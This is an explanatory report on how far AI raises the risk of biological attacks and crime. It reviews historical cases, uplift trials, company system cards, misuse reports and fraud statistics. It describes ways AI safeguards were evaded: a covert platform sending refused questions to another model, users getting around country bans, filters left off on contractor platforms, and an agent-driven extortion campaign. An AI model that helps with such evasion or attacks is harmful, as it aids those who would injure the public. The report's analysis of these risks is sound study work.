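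Danzig's team interviewed former members of the cult and found several reasons why its biological weapons failed. Seiichi Endo, who led the biological work, was a virologist with little experience of bacteria. Contamination spoiled production, and the cult never found an effective way to spread what it made. One member fell into a vat of botulinum toxin, nearly drowned and showed no signs of illness. Senior members exaggerated their progress to please Asahara. The police were remarkably lax, but even their occasional activity frightened the cult into shelving its programmes several times.

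Aum already had a trained virologist, the kind of expert whose ability Amodei fears AI will give to everyone, and that was not enough. This should reduce the alarm a little. But Endo was trained in the wrong field, and AI could plausibly advise people working outside their own. Chan and colleagues expect experts in neighbouring fields to use it this way. Sandbrink points out that Endo had written instructions for one crucial step and still failed at it. He thinks Endo might have succeeded with an assistant that could tailor the instructions and work out what had gone wrong.

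Lack of skill was one cause of Aum's failure, and better advice might have made up for some of it. A chatbot seems less likely to have stopped the cult's leaders from flattering Asahara or made the cult less afraid of the police.

In 2001, someone posted anthrax to American media offices and two senators. Twenty-two people fell ill, and five of them died. The US Justice Department closed its investigation in February 2010, concluding that Bruce Ivins, a government microbiologist who had died in 2008, had acted alone. A National Research Council committee then reviewed the science and found that laboratory evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax came from (CIDRAP News, *NRC: Data insufficient for firm conclusion in anthrax case*, 2011). The committee also found it difficult to say what skills the attacker had needed. The FBI replied that it had relied on the whole investigation,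 not only the science.

If the investigators were right, the attacker was one of the few people with the necessary expertise, which fits the premise that lack of skill holds others back. But Ivins also worked in a laboratory that held anthrax, so the case can't show whether knowledge or access mattered more, and a chatbot provides only knowledge. Chan and colleagues treat such insiders as a separate risk, because they can get around the checks that stop outsiders and need less help from a model.

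Neither case involved a disease that spreads easily from person to person. The attack that Amodei fears most has no precedent among terrorists, so history is a weak guide to how difficult it would be and how many people it would kill.

### Skill that instructions don't teach

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies past weapons programmes at George Mason University, makes the most developed case against the premise that AI can supply what attackers lack. Her paper *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* argues that since the 1980s people have predicted that one new technology after another would make biological weapons easy to build. It argues that they confuse written information with tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people gain by doing something and often can't put into words.

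Her best example is a Soviet anthrax weapon. A Russian institute designed it and sent detailed instructions and samples to a factory in Kazakhstan. The factory's staff were professionals with state backing, but they could not make the weapon until a team from the institute came to work beside them. They then needed three more years to adapt the process to the new site, and the whole effort took five years.

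Some tacit knowledge belongs to an individual, who may not notice the small habits that make an experiment succeed, and some belongs to a team and is lost when the team breaks up. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley adds that beginners can't tell when an AI's instructions contain a serious mistake. Even perfect instructions would not give them the manual skill or the judgement to adapt a method to their own laboratory.

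Sandbrink also divided tacit knowledge into kinds, but his conclusion was less reassuring. He expected AI to help little with physical dexterity, such as handling laboratory equipment. He thought it might well provide the undocumented tips that experts could explain if asked, and combine knowledge normally spread across several specialists. Laboratory robots might later take over some of the manual work. Amodei's comparison with technical support rests on the same idea, that a person who can ask questions at every step needs less experience than one who has only a manual.

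The objection is strongest for complete beginners, and the trials so far are consistent with it, since they found larger gains in computer work than in laboratory work. It is weaker for people with some university biology. Chan and colleagues think these people may gain more from AI than novices do, because they can ask more precise questions and check the answers. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, whether AI mainly helps novices or existing experts is still under debate.

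### Few people try

Another objection is that hardly anyone may want to commit a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack. Barak notes that such attacks are very rare. Criminals, states and bored individuals, by contrast, carry out cyberattacks all the time.

Amodei thinks the best objection to his view is that bad actors may not use a helpful model even if they have one. A biological attack might infect the attacker, is hard to aim at particular people, and doesn't suit the military-style fantasies of many violent individuals. It might also take months of patient work, which most disturbed loners could not sustain. He replies that these are weak protections. The kinds of violence that attract people change, ideological terrorists can be very patient, as the September 11 hijackers were, and it would take only one person with the motive and the means. He would still bet against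 an attack happening as soon as one becomes widely possible, but he sees a serious risk building up over several years and millions of people.

The rarity of past biological attacks doesn't show whether few people wanted to attack or many wanted to and couldn't. Chemical attacks are also rare. If Danzig is right that chemical weapons are easier to make than biological ones, a shortage of skill doesn't fully explain why chemical attacks are rare, and motive probably matters too.

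AI could affect the number of attempts as well as their chance of success. Sandbrink warned that more people might try if the task merely seemed more achievable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten groups try each year and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success. The yearly chance of at least one successful attack is then about 1%. If AI triples each group's chance, the yearly risk rises to about 3%. If the number of groups also grows to fifty, it rises to about 14%. Most tests of AI models examine only how much the models help someone who has already decided to try.

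### Organisation and secrecy

To turn a dangerous microbe into a weapon, someone has to produce enough of it, keep it stable, test it and find a way to release it. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley stresses that each stage takes different skills. A failure at one stage can ruin the work done at the others. Her earlier book *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2015) describes developing such weapons as slow and expensive, with results that rarely match expectations, however much a programme spends. Secrecy makes this worse, because people who hide their work from outsiders, and often from each other, learn more slowly.

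Sandbrink replies that AI might make a large organisation unnecessary. The Soviet and Iraqi programmes struggled to coordinate large teams in secret. If AI agents could do most of the scientific work, a small group might manage what once took an institute, with fewer people to hide and coordinate. He made this forecast in 2023 about the longer term. Agents have since become far more capable, but mostly at work they can do entirely on a computer.

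The objection also depends on what the attacker wants. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley takes many of her examples from states, which wanted weapons that an army could store and use reliably. A terrorist might settle for much less. If Ivins sent the anthrax letters, he did so without an organisation, but they killed five people, not the millions in Amodei's scenario. Chan and colleagues recommend that researchers measure AI's help separately for lone actors, groups, insiders and states. A state that gains little relative to what it already knows may still do more with it than a lone actor who gains a lot of information but can't use it.

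### Defences

Even if AI enables more people to attack, better defences could stop them or limit the harm. Screening DNA orders is one defence that applies before an attacker has anything to release. Companies that make DNA to order for researchers can check each order for dangerous sequences before filling it. Chan and colleagues call DNA synthesis a critical control point because it turns a design on a computer into a physical molecule.

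Some of the leading companies already screened orders voluntarily in 2023, and Sandbrink reported that they wanted a legal minimum for everyone. When Amodei wrote in January 2026, no US federal rule required companies to screen. He cited an MIT study in which 36 of 38 suppliers filled an order that contained the sequence of a dangerous virus. Even when companies screen well, many systems may miss an unfamiliar design because they look for similarity to known threats, so they will have to improve as the design tools do. Amodei supports a legal requirement to screen, but only as an addition to safeguards on AI models.

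Ben Ouagrham-Gormley would put more effort into disrupting programmes. She recommends stronger export controls and on-site inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons. She thinks inspections would help even if they never caught anyone, because the threat of one can make a secret programme stop work, move its equipment or destroy its stocks. Aum's reaction to the police supports this view.

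Other defences limit the damage after a release. Health authorities can monitor for new diseases to catch outbreaks early. Researchers can prepare quickly adaptable vaccines and drugs that work against many viruses. Better masks and cleaner indoor air would slow the spread of a disease even before anyone identifies it. Amodei also suggests that governments promise in advance to buy protective equipment at an agreed price in an emergency, so that suppliers have a reason to stockpile it. Most of these measures would also help against natural pandemics, so they are worth having even if the argument about AI is wrong.

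Amodei doubts that they will be enough. He expects much of the damage to happen before a response begins, unless the response is extremely fast, so he puts more weight on prevention. Barak expects AI to help defenders more than attackers in computer security, but has "less of a clear sense" of the balance in biology. He notes that governments can take drastic steps in an emergency, as they did with stay-at-home orders during the COVID-19 pandemic. If AI turns out badly, he guesses that the cause will be a mixture of many problems rather than a single catastrophe.

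Barak is more definite about the limits of model safeguards. He expects that companies will not always be able to keep dangerous advice from people who want it, because open-source models keep improving. He regards refusals by AI models as a way to "buy time" for building other defences. Some of these, such as drugs against a broad range of viruses, need new science. Governments could pass a screening law and stockpile masks without it, well before they know how much time the refusals have given them.

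## What studies of AI help in biology have found

Experiments can partly show whether AI supplies the skill a would-be attacker lacks. Researchers can't ask volunteers to make a biological weapon, so they choose a safe task that calls for similar skills. One group of volunteers is allowed to use AI models, while a control group has only the ordinary internet. If the AI group does better, the difference is called uplift.

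Researchers usually assign people to the groups at random, so neither is likely to start with more talent. They often report the result as a ratio. If 10% of the control group and 20% of the AI group finish the task, the ratio is 2. A ratio of 1 means AI made no difference. Because luck matters a lot in small groups, they add a 95% interval, which is roughly the range of true ratios consistent with the data.

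Such an experiment tests only one premise of the bioweapons argument. Volunteers don't have to obtain materials in secret, hide from the police or intend to kill anyone. Turner (2026), in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, therefore distinguishes the results of biosecurity tests from an estimate of real-world risk.

### From written plans to laboratory work

Two well-known early trials came out in January 2024. RAND asked small teams to plan a fictional biological attack, some with a language model and some without, and experts found no statistically significant difference in how workable the plans were. OpenAI set written tasks for 100 people, half of them biologists with doctorates and half students. Those who had GPT-4 as well as the internet scored higher for accuracy, by less than one point out of ten on average, but the gain could have been due to chance. Both trials used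 models from 2023 and tested only what people could write down, so they are now mostly of historical interest.

Models then improved quickly on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. One benchmark, the Virology Capabilities Test, measures how well a model can help with practical laboratory problems. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model did better than 94% of virology experts on questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). But a benchmark tests the model by itself, so it can't show whether a beginner would get equally good help from the model or be able to use that help.

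Two larger trials with human participants appeared in February 2026. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) gave novices biology problems to solve on a computer. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested novices in a real laboratory at Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology. Earlier hands-on studies were rare, and most were short or had no more than ten participants.

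| | Zhang and colleagues | Hong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 57 novices: 10 without a science background, 47 with one | 153 novices, mostly undergraduates |
| Comparison group | Internet only; the 10 non-scientists alternated between AI and no AI | 76 people with internet only, against 77 with internet and AI |
| Work | Eight sets of problems on a computer | Five practical tasks over eight weeks |
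| AI models | First half of 2025 | Mid-2025 |
| Main measure | Accuracy of answers | Completion of three core tasks |
| Result | AI users 4.16 times as accurate | 5.2% with AI, 6.6% without; ratio 0.79 |
| 95% interval | 2.63 to 6.87 | 0.24 to 2.62 |

AI helped a great deal on the computer tasks. Zhang and colleagues had expert scores for four of the eight sets, and novices with AI beat the experts on three of them. The experts worked without AI and had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while the novices had ample time, so the comparison may favor the novices. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information from the models, despite the safeguards.

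*Novice Uplift?*, a critique of this trial, points out that accuracy rose from about 5% to 17%. People with AI therefore still got roughly five answers in six wrong. This is a fair warning against reading "four times as accurate" as "competent", though the questions were very hard and the same novices outscored some experts. A bigger weakness may be that only ten people worked on the six written sets. A few of them also found some of the questions online.

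The laboratory trial was much closer to the real problem. Participants worked alone in 39 four-hour sessions. They had safety training and a four-hour course on using AI, but no biology teaching, and had to work out for themselves which materials to ask for. The AI group could use any current model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. The tasks ranged from measuring liquids accurately to producing a harmless virus, and together modelled the work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The staff who scored the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

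Only nine people finished the three core tasks, four with AI and five without. The AI users did better on some parts of the work. 68.8% of them succeeded at a task that involved keeping cells alive, compared with 55.3% of the control group, and they took about six days less. Hong and colleagues also divided the work into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

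Because so few people had finished, they pooled the results from all five tasks in a statistical model. The model gave a ratio of 1.42 for a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They decided on this analysis after the fact, so it deserves less weight than the main comparison, which they had registered before the trial began.

### What "no significant difference" does and doesn't exclude

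The main result doesn't rule out the possibility that AI helps beginners in the laboratory. The interval runs from AI users being about a quarter as likely as internet users to finish to their being more than two and a half times as likely. If 6.6% is the true success rate without AI, the true rate with AI could be anywhere from about 1.6% to about 17%.

The result doesn't contradict the relative gain people had expected. When they planned the trial, Hong and colleagues assumed that 18.8% would succeed without AI and 40.4% with it, a ratio of about 2.1. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virology experts and 30 superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events) to predict the results. The forecasts were 12% without AI and 27% with it, a ratio of 2.25. Both ratios fall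 inside the interval. The forecasters' clearest mistake was underestimating the difficulty of the work. Their forecast of 27% would have meant about 21 people in the AI group finishing, but only four did.

With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. Hong and colleagues calculated that if AI had doubled the odds of finishing, a trial with these success rates would have detected the effect only about 36% of the time. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* acknowledges that one or two lucky participants can change the result. Two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead by six to five.

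The trial makes a very large effect unlikely, since a fourfold gain like the one on the computer tasks is well outside the interval. Whatever the true ratio is, 73 of the 77 people who had chatbots from mid-2025 failed, so the chatbots clearly didn't turn beginners into competent virologists.

A real attacker would face some difficulties that the volunteers didn't. The organisers supplied a fully equipped laboratory and materials, they simplified some of the tasks, and nobody had to combine the tasks into one project. But an attacker might have more than eight weeks, a partner and a newer model.

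### Why the two trials point different ways

Part of the explanation is that experts write most biology benchmarks, in technical language and with the relevant facts included. A beginner at a laboratory bench first has to notice that something has gone wrong, then describe it, and then judge whether the answer makes sense. Even in computer-based tasks, beginners don't get all the help the models could give. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, the models often scored higher by themselves than the novices using them. In the laboratory, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture for a model to examine. More practice might not fully solve this problem, since the heaviest AI users did no better at the cell task than the lightest.

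Some skills are also hard to convey in text. Both groups in the laboratory named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Between weeks two and eight of the trial, people who had AI came to think it was less helpful, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

These findings fit Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument that written instructions can't replace tacit knowledge, but the cell task fits it less well. Hong and colleagues expected the task to be difficult because people traditionally learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the control group managed it with the internet alone. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, go further and warn biosecurity professionals against relying on attackers' inexperience in the laboratory. All three work at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that helped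 to run the computer trial.

A difficult late step can also hide real progress earlier on. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 people using AI reach the difficult step, compared with 40 in the control group, and that one in ten of those who reach it go on to finish. Five people with AI and four without it would then finish. A trial that counted only finishers would almost certainly report no significant difference, even though AI had helped ten more people reach the difficult step.

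Bad advice was another cause. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a joint analysis by SecureBio and RAND, re-examined the AI group's conversations and notebooks for one of the tasks. In the original analysis, 56 people had chosen suitable materials on the computer but only 12 of them then succeeded in the lab, which made it look as though about four in five had failed for lack of practical skill.

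The notebooks were evidence against this. Many of the 56 had ordered both the right materials and wrong ones, then used the wrong ones. In their last attempt, 27 people used the wrong materials and four more used the wrong method. That left only 29 who could have succeeded, of whom 12 (41%) did. The models had often given wrong advice about choices that people make entirely on a computer, where AI should have been most useful. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make these mistakes.

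Sixty people in the AI group ordered materials. If all of them had made the right choices and succeeded at the same 41% rate, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. The true number would probably be lower, because the people who chose well may also have been better with their hands. This estimate also covers only one task, not the whole sequence. But a repeat of the trial with current models might well find a larger effect, and the 2025 result is poor evidence about what a beginner could do with AI at the end of 2026.

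### Why companies acted before the trials were finished

In May 2025, a month before the laboratory trial began, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards. Its own tests had included small trials of whether the model helped people plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Zhang and colleagues note that such company trials had only about 8 to 10 participants, but that Anthropic's showed notable uplift. According to a summary of Anthropic's *System card* (2025), which describes the company's tests of the model, Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 had reached the company's threshold for dangerous help, so it applied the stricter protections it had planned for that threshold. The International AI Safety Report 2026 says several companies did much the same in 2025 because they could not rule out that their new models would help novices make weapons.

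This reasoning reverses the burden of proof used in a scientific trial. Researchers running a trial start by assuming that AI has no effect and look for strong evidence that it has one. The companies wanted strong evidence that their models would not help a novice much. The interval of 0.24 to 2.62 is too wide to provide either kind of evidence. A trial can find no significant uplift from a model even when uplift can't be ruled out, so the laboratory result doesn't show that the safeguards were a mistake.

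The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap in Anthropic's safeguards from May 2025 to April 2026. The filters that block help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors talk to the company's models and give feedback. Roughly 50,000 people had access, and they produced about 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, but Anthropic admitted that many of these vendors could not have screened out even the less capable kind of attacker. Any of the contractors could have asked for dangerous help, but the figures don't show how many did.

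### What Anthropic says about its newest models

By 2026 Anthropic assumed that its best models could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It is harder to judge whether a model could replace the rare experts a well-resourced group would need to develop a new one.

In the June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that the model could not, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". The company thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September it reached the same verdict on Mythos 5.1, "with some uncertainty".

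The November card for Mythos 5.2 gives more detail, some of it quoted in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Teams used the model on two stand-in scenarios, one about viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that people without the model would need 15 working days to reproduce what the teams submitted, up from 8.4 days for an earlier model, Opus 5.5. Most participants (13 of 16 in one scenario and 14 of 16 in the other) thought they couldn't have done the task in 16 hours without the model. Yet no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model was very good at literature review and computational analysis, but poor at judging which ideas were new and which details mattered.

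Estimates by graders and participants are weaker evidence than a comparison with a control group, as the laboratory trial shows. Participants who had no AI grew more confident about its value, while those who had it grew less confident. The feasibility scores are more reassuring, but it is hard to know how reassuring. Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 didn't cross the threshold for replacing experts, but complains that Anthropic hasn't made clear what score would have crossed it. He also doubts that this method would identify in advance the first model to cross it.

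The tests may be falling behind the models too. When MCNAIR's outside reviewers assessed Anthropic's judgement of Mythos 5.1, the newest automated test they knew of for the higher threshold dated from May 2026, when Anthropic published the system card for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8. Testing a chat model by itself can also miss what it could do with other software. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that helped to fund the laboratory trial, warns that agents and specialised biological tools may together have abilities that neither shows when tested alone.

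Given these doubts, Anthropic has restricted access instead of waiting for a clearer answer. When it released Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, it deliberately blocked almost all biology questions, including harmless ones, and later narrowed the block. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two current versions are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong biology safeguards, while organisations doing biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos.

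### Five cases of suspected misuse

Trials and system cards show what people could do with AI, but there is much less evidence of what they actually try to do. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) described five cases from the company's platform in which people had used Claude for work that could support biological weapons. Anthropic knew of no other private firm that had published such evidence.

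All five cases involved working scientists, and Anthropic wrote, "We do not assert that they intended harm". Three concerned research on viruses and two concerned toxins. The same work might lead to a vaccine or a painkiller, or to a weapon. The company was suspicious mostly because of the context. The users had got around its ban on access from their countries, some had links to military or state programmes, and some had hidden what they were doing.

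In the first case, Anthropic's filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have made a virus spread more easily and evade the immune system. The applicants appeared to be civilians but planned to do the work at a military research institute. Investigators traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to American models. Its developers had arranged for a competitor's model to answer questions that Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, but the operator returned within days.

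The amount of help varied widely. One researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about a potential pandemic virus. The filters restricted this work to Anthropic's weakest models, and the company estimated that these models gave mainly clerical help with data analysis and study design. In another case, a much stronger model, Opus 5, drafted an entire grant application in about an hour, including the hypothesis, experiments and statistics. The filters didn't stop it because the application was explicitly about weakening a virus.

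The toxin researchers met little resistance either. Anthropic had designed its filters to keep beginners away from known weapons with potentially catastrophic effects, but these were experts working on new compounds with plausible medical uses. One of them told Claude to keep the descriptions of certain toxins and viral proteins vague in progress reports for a national programme. This request might suggest a weapons project, but scientists also have commercial and bureaucratic reasons to be vague. Anthropic concluded that filters can't reliably identify a user's intent in such technical work, and that the company should offer the most advanced biological abilities only to vetted users.

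Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who had reviewed the report before its release, was more alarmed by the cases. In the New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, he called them "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading AI models. His description goes further than the published evidence, which establishes state support and concealment but not a weapons programme. McPhillips's CNN report, *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, kept closer to the company's wording and described uses that "could support" the development of such weapons.

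Anthropic did not think the cases showed that an attack was imminent. It had also searched 30 days of activity linked to what it called adversarial state institutions and found about 35 separate research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. But the cases suggest that the trials have mostly studied the wrong people, or at least too narrow a group. Testing beginners in a Boston-area laboratory doesn't show how much AI would help a trained virologist who has a state grant, a secure laboratory and colleagues to consult.

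Anthropic's records also can't be used to measure how common such work is, because they cover only the requests that reach its own models. The platform in the first case was already sending its most sensitive requests elsewhere, and a scientist who runs an open-weight model on a private computer doesn't have to send requests to any company.

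## Criminal use of AI

The evidence about AI and biological weapons consists of trials and a few suspicious cases, whereas crime already has many victims. People in England and Wales experience millions of frauds a year, but it is hard to tell how many would have happened without AI.

Criminal use of AI means breaking the law with its help, for gain or to abuse another person. Terrorists may commit similar acts, but they do so to kill or frighten people for a cause. State operations serve a government's aims, such as espionage or sabotage. Some harmful uses of AI are legal. Lichtenberg (2025), in *‘Intelligence too cheap to meter’ is AI’s next frontier, Sam Altman says*, reported that the worries Sam Altman voiced at the Federal Reserve included emotional overreliance on AI, especially among young people. A company whose chatbot encourages such overreliance may do harm without committing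 a crime.

The same act can be both a crime and a state operation. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which covers complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, describes North Koreans who trick foreign companies into hiring them as remote IT workers. This defrauds the employers, and the wages help to fund North Korea's weapons programme. Europol's *The evolving threat landscape. How encryption, proxies and AI are expanding cybercrime* (2026), a survey by the EU's police agency, describes hostile states using criminal networks to carry out disruptive attacks.

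### What criminals do to their victims

Fraud is deception for gain, and banks classify it by who makes the payment. In unauthorised fraud, as UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) calls it, a thief uses someone's card or account without permission. In authorised fraud, a criminal tricks victims into sending the money themselves. Some of these victims mean to pay a real person or company, such as their solicitor, but an impostor diverts the payment. Others pay the person they meant to pay, but the goods, investment or romance turns out to be fake.

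AI can help with all of these deceptions. The FBI describes criminals who clone a relative's voice to fake an emergency and others who use chatbots to produce thousands of different conversations with potential investors. Victims reported losing more than $5 million to fake emergencies in 2025.

Identity theft often comes before fraud. A criminal uses someone's personal details to open an account in that person's name or take over an existing one. Cifas, a British fraud-prevention body, recorded nearly 130,000 cases of identity fraud in the first half of 2026, 9% more than a year earlier (Infosecurity Magazine, *UK Fraud Cases Hit Record High in 2026*, 2026). Criminals also use deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio) to pass identity checks, according to two fraud-detection companies that wrote a foreword to UK Finance's report.

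Extortionists target both organisations and individuals. Ransomware is malicious software that locks an organisation's computers until it pays. Europol counted more than 120 active ransomware brands in 2025 and found that gangs increasingly threaten to publish stolen data instead of just locking it. The FBI received more than 75,000 submissions in 2025 about sextortion, in which someone threatens to publish a victim's intimate pictures. More than 11,000 came from people under 20, who reported losing only $1.3 million, though financial losses clearly don't capture the harm this crime does to them.

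Offenders use AI to create images of child sexual abuse or to alter pictures of real children. Europol says AI tools have multiplied the amount of such material online, which makes it harder for police to find the real children who need protection. In one case, a 28-year-old sold subscriptions to AI-generated abuse images and ran a community of about 1,500 members. Danish police made the first arrest in 2024. By the end of 2025, investigators in several countries had identified 273 suspects and arrested 25 people.

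### How much crime involves AI

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025. Reported losses were $20.9 billion, 26% more than the year before. The centre labelled 22,364 of the complaints (2.2%) as AI-related, and these accounted for 4.3% of the losses.

| Type of crime | All reported losses | AI-related losses | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $8,649 million | $632 million | 7.3% |
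| Business email compromise (false payment instructions) | $3,047 million | $30 million | 1.0% |
| Fake technical or customer support | $2,135 million | $19 million | 0.9% |
| Romance and similar confidence scams | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |
| Identity theft | $186 million | $1.6 million | 0.9% |
| Extortion | $122 million | $2.9 million | 2.4% |
| Ransomware | $32 million | None | 0% |
| All complaints | $20,877 million | $893 million | 4.3% |

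These shares are probably too low, because the label depends on what victims report, and the FBI points out that many victims don't realise how far AI may be involved. The ransomware figures are especially weak because they usually leave out lost business and repairs, and some victims report no loss.

Labeling a complaint as AI-related doesn't show that AI caused the loss. Someone who lost their savings after watching a deepfake of a celebrity might also have believed a well-written letter. The average AI-related investment complaint involved a loss of about $145,000, compared with about $117,000 for other investment complaints. AI may make these scams more persuasive, but criminals may also be more likely to use AI on richer targets.

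The FBI first reported AI-related losses in its 2025 figures, so there is no trend yet. But total losses rose by about $4.3 billion that year. Even if none of the AI-related losses would have happened without AI, they would account for only about a fifth of the increase.

British statistics classify fraud by type, not by the technology used. UK Finance's members recorded 4.06 million cases of fraud in 2025, up 11%, and losses of £1.28 billion, up 4%. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) surveys people about their experiences, so its figures include unreported crimes. It estimated 4.5 million frauds against individuals in England and Wales in the year to June 2026, 11% more than the year before.

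The longer trend is more suggestive of a role for AI. The ONS survey estimated about 3.4 million frauds in the year to March 2017, 3.2 million in the year to March 2024 and 4.2 million in the year to March 2025. The latest rise came after generative AI had become widely available. But the increase was in bank and credit account fraud, which usually involves stolen or falsely obtained card and account details and was already established long before chatbots.

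News reports sometimes attribute fraud to AI on weak evidence. City AM's *Fraud losses surge as scammers use AI to manipulate victims* took the two-thirds share of authorised fraud cases that began online as a sign that scammers were using AI. But scammers can place a fake advertisement on a social network without AI, and the cases that began online accounted for only a little over 30% of the losses.

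ASIS International's *Fraud Now Fastest Growing Area Organized Crime* puts the EU's losses from cyber-enabled fraud at $64.1 billion in 2025. Europol calls fraud the fastest-growing area of organised crime and believes generative AI has accelerated it. Europol bases this judgement on police reporting, not on a count of AI cases.

### Cases from company reports

Companies that make AI models can see evidence that crime statistics miss, such as what criminals ask the models to do. In August 2025, Anthropic described one of the best-known cases, an attack that hit several kinds of organisation. According to HSToday's *Report Details How Cybercriminals Are Exploiting AI for Extortion, Fraud, and Ransomware*, the attack used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions.

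AI did much of the work, which heise's *Threat report* says ranged from researching the targets to writing malicious software and the ransom demands. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic says its chatbot Claude used in extortion, fraud schemes* adds that Claude helped tailor the threats psychologically, that all 17 attacks took place within about a month, and that some demands exceeded $500,000. If every victim had paid $500,000, the total would have been $8.5 million. The speed is more worrying than the sum, particularly since heise attributes the whole campaign to one criminal.

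The same report covered the North Korean job fraud. According to heise, many of the workers lacked the skills for their jobs and consulted Claude constantly, first to get through the application and then to do the work. This is a clear example of uplift. The FBI has identified dozens of victim companies through complaints, and says some workers also stole confidential data. The losses are hard to add up because the employers received some work for the wages they paid.

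In a later study, Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, according to a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). About two-thirds had used AI to write malware or for similar work. The law firm concluded that AI was making attackers more dangerous and their attacks more autonomous.

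However, a list of banned accounts does not measure crime, and some of the account holders may never have harmed anyone. The list, like the five biological cases, involves only Anthropic's own models. The September 2026 report that described those cases again included scams and fraud among its seven areas of misuse, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026).

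### How ordinary crime could become a catastrophe

The argument that criminal use of AI could be catastrophic begins with cost. If a gang pays someone $5 to talk to each potential victim, and one in 500 hands over $2,000, the gang takes in an average of $4 per conversation and loses $1. If a chatbot can hold the same conversation for 50 cents, the gang makes $3.50 each time. It can then profitably target people who weren't worth the effort before, and it can approach millions of them.

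As AI increases the volume of crime, banks have to check more payments and police have more cases than they can investigate. As fakes improve, a familiar voice or face no longer proves who someone is. People have to treat every call, message and video as a possible fraud, which makes ordinary business slower and more expensive.

In July 2025, Altman warned bankers about this loss of trust in identity. Lichtenberg quotes him as saying that AI "has fully defeated most of the ways that people authenticate currently", except passwords. Altman urged the bankers to stop accepting a voice or an image alone as proof of identity. His forecast of a "fraud crisis" therefore depends partly on whether banks change their checks in time.

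The UK government's "AI Wild West" scenario describes what might follow with only moderate technical progress by 2030. In it, anyone can easily clone a voice, and free language models write large amounts of text that nobody can identify as machine-written. Mainstream AI companies have fairly good safeguards, but misuse is hard to control because so many other developers, including open-source groups and authoritarian states, also offer models. Countries struggle to punish criminals who work across borders. Cyberattacks and fraud are starting to overwhelm public bodies and businesses, and officials wonder whether they need AI to enforce the law.

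Even in this scenario, new digital industries are growing, and people who use AI to improve their skills become more productive. The British planners were describing a country with a very serious crime problem, not total collapse, and it would take a further argument to show that such a problem would lead to catastrophe.

### Whether AI adds crime or replaces older methods

A criminal who writes fraudulent emails with a chatbot may only have switched from writing them by hand. In that case, AI-related crimes would rise while the total number of crimes stayed the same.

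Some British figures fit this idea. The ONS found no statistically significant change in its main measure of crime in the year to June 2026. Computer misuse, which includes hacking and viruses, rose 23% in that year but was still 54% below its level in the year to March 2017. According to the foreword to UK Finance's report, older techniques such as malware have declined as criminals turn to manipulating people.

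AI may also change the economics less than the example of the imaginary gang suggests, because some gangs already have cheap labour. The FBI says that criminal organisations in Southeast Asia run most cryptocurrency investment scams, which cost Americans $7.2 billion in 2025, and that they use trafficked people as forced labour. A gang that pays its workers nothing saves less by replacing them with AI than one that pays wages. It might still want AI to work in languages its captives don't speak, or to expand faster than it could by holding more people captive.

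Criminals can also operate on a very large scale using automation without AI. In October 2025, police broke up a Latvian network that rented criminals access to 40,000 SIM cards. The service had helped create more than 49 million online accounts. Europol thinks fraud networks will keep recovering as long as they can buy SIM cards in bulk, so a rule limiting those sales might reduce fraud more than a safeguard on an AI model.

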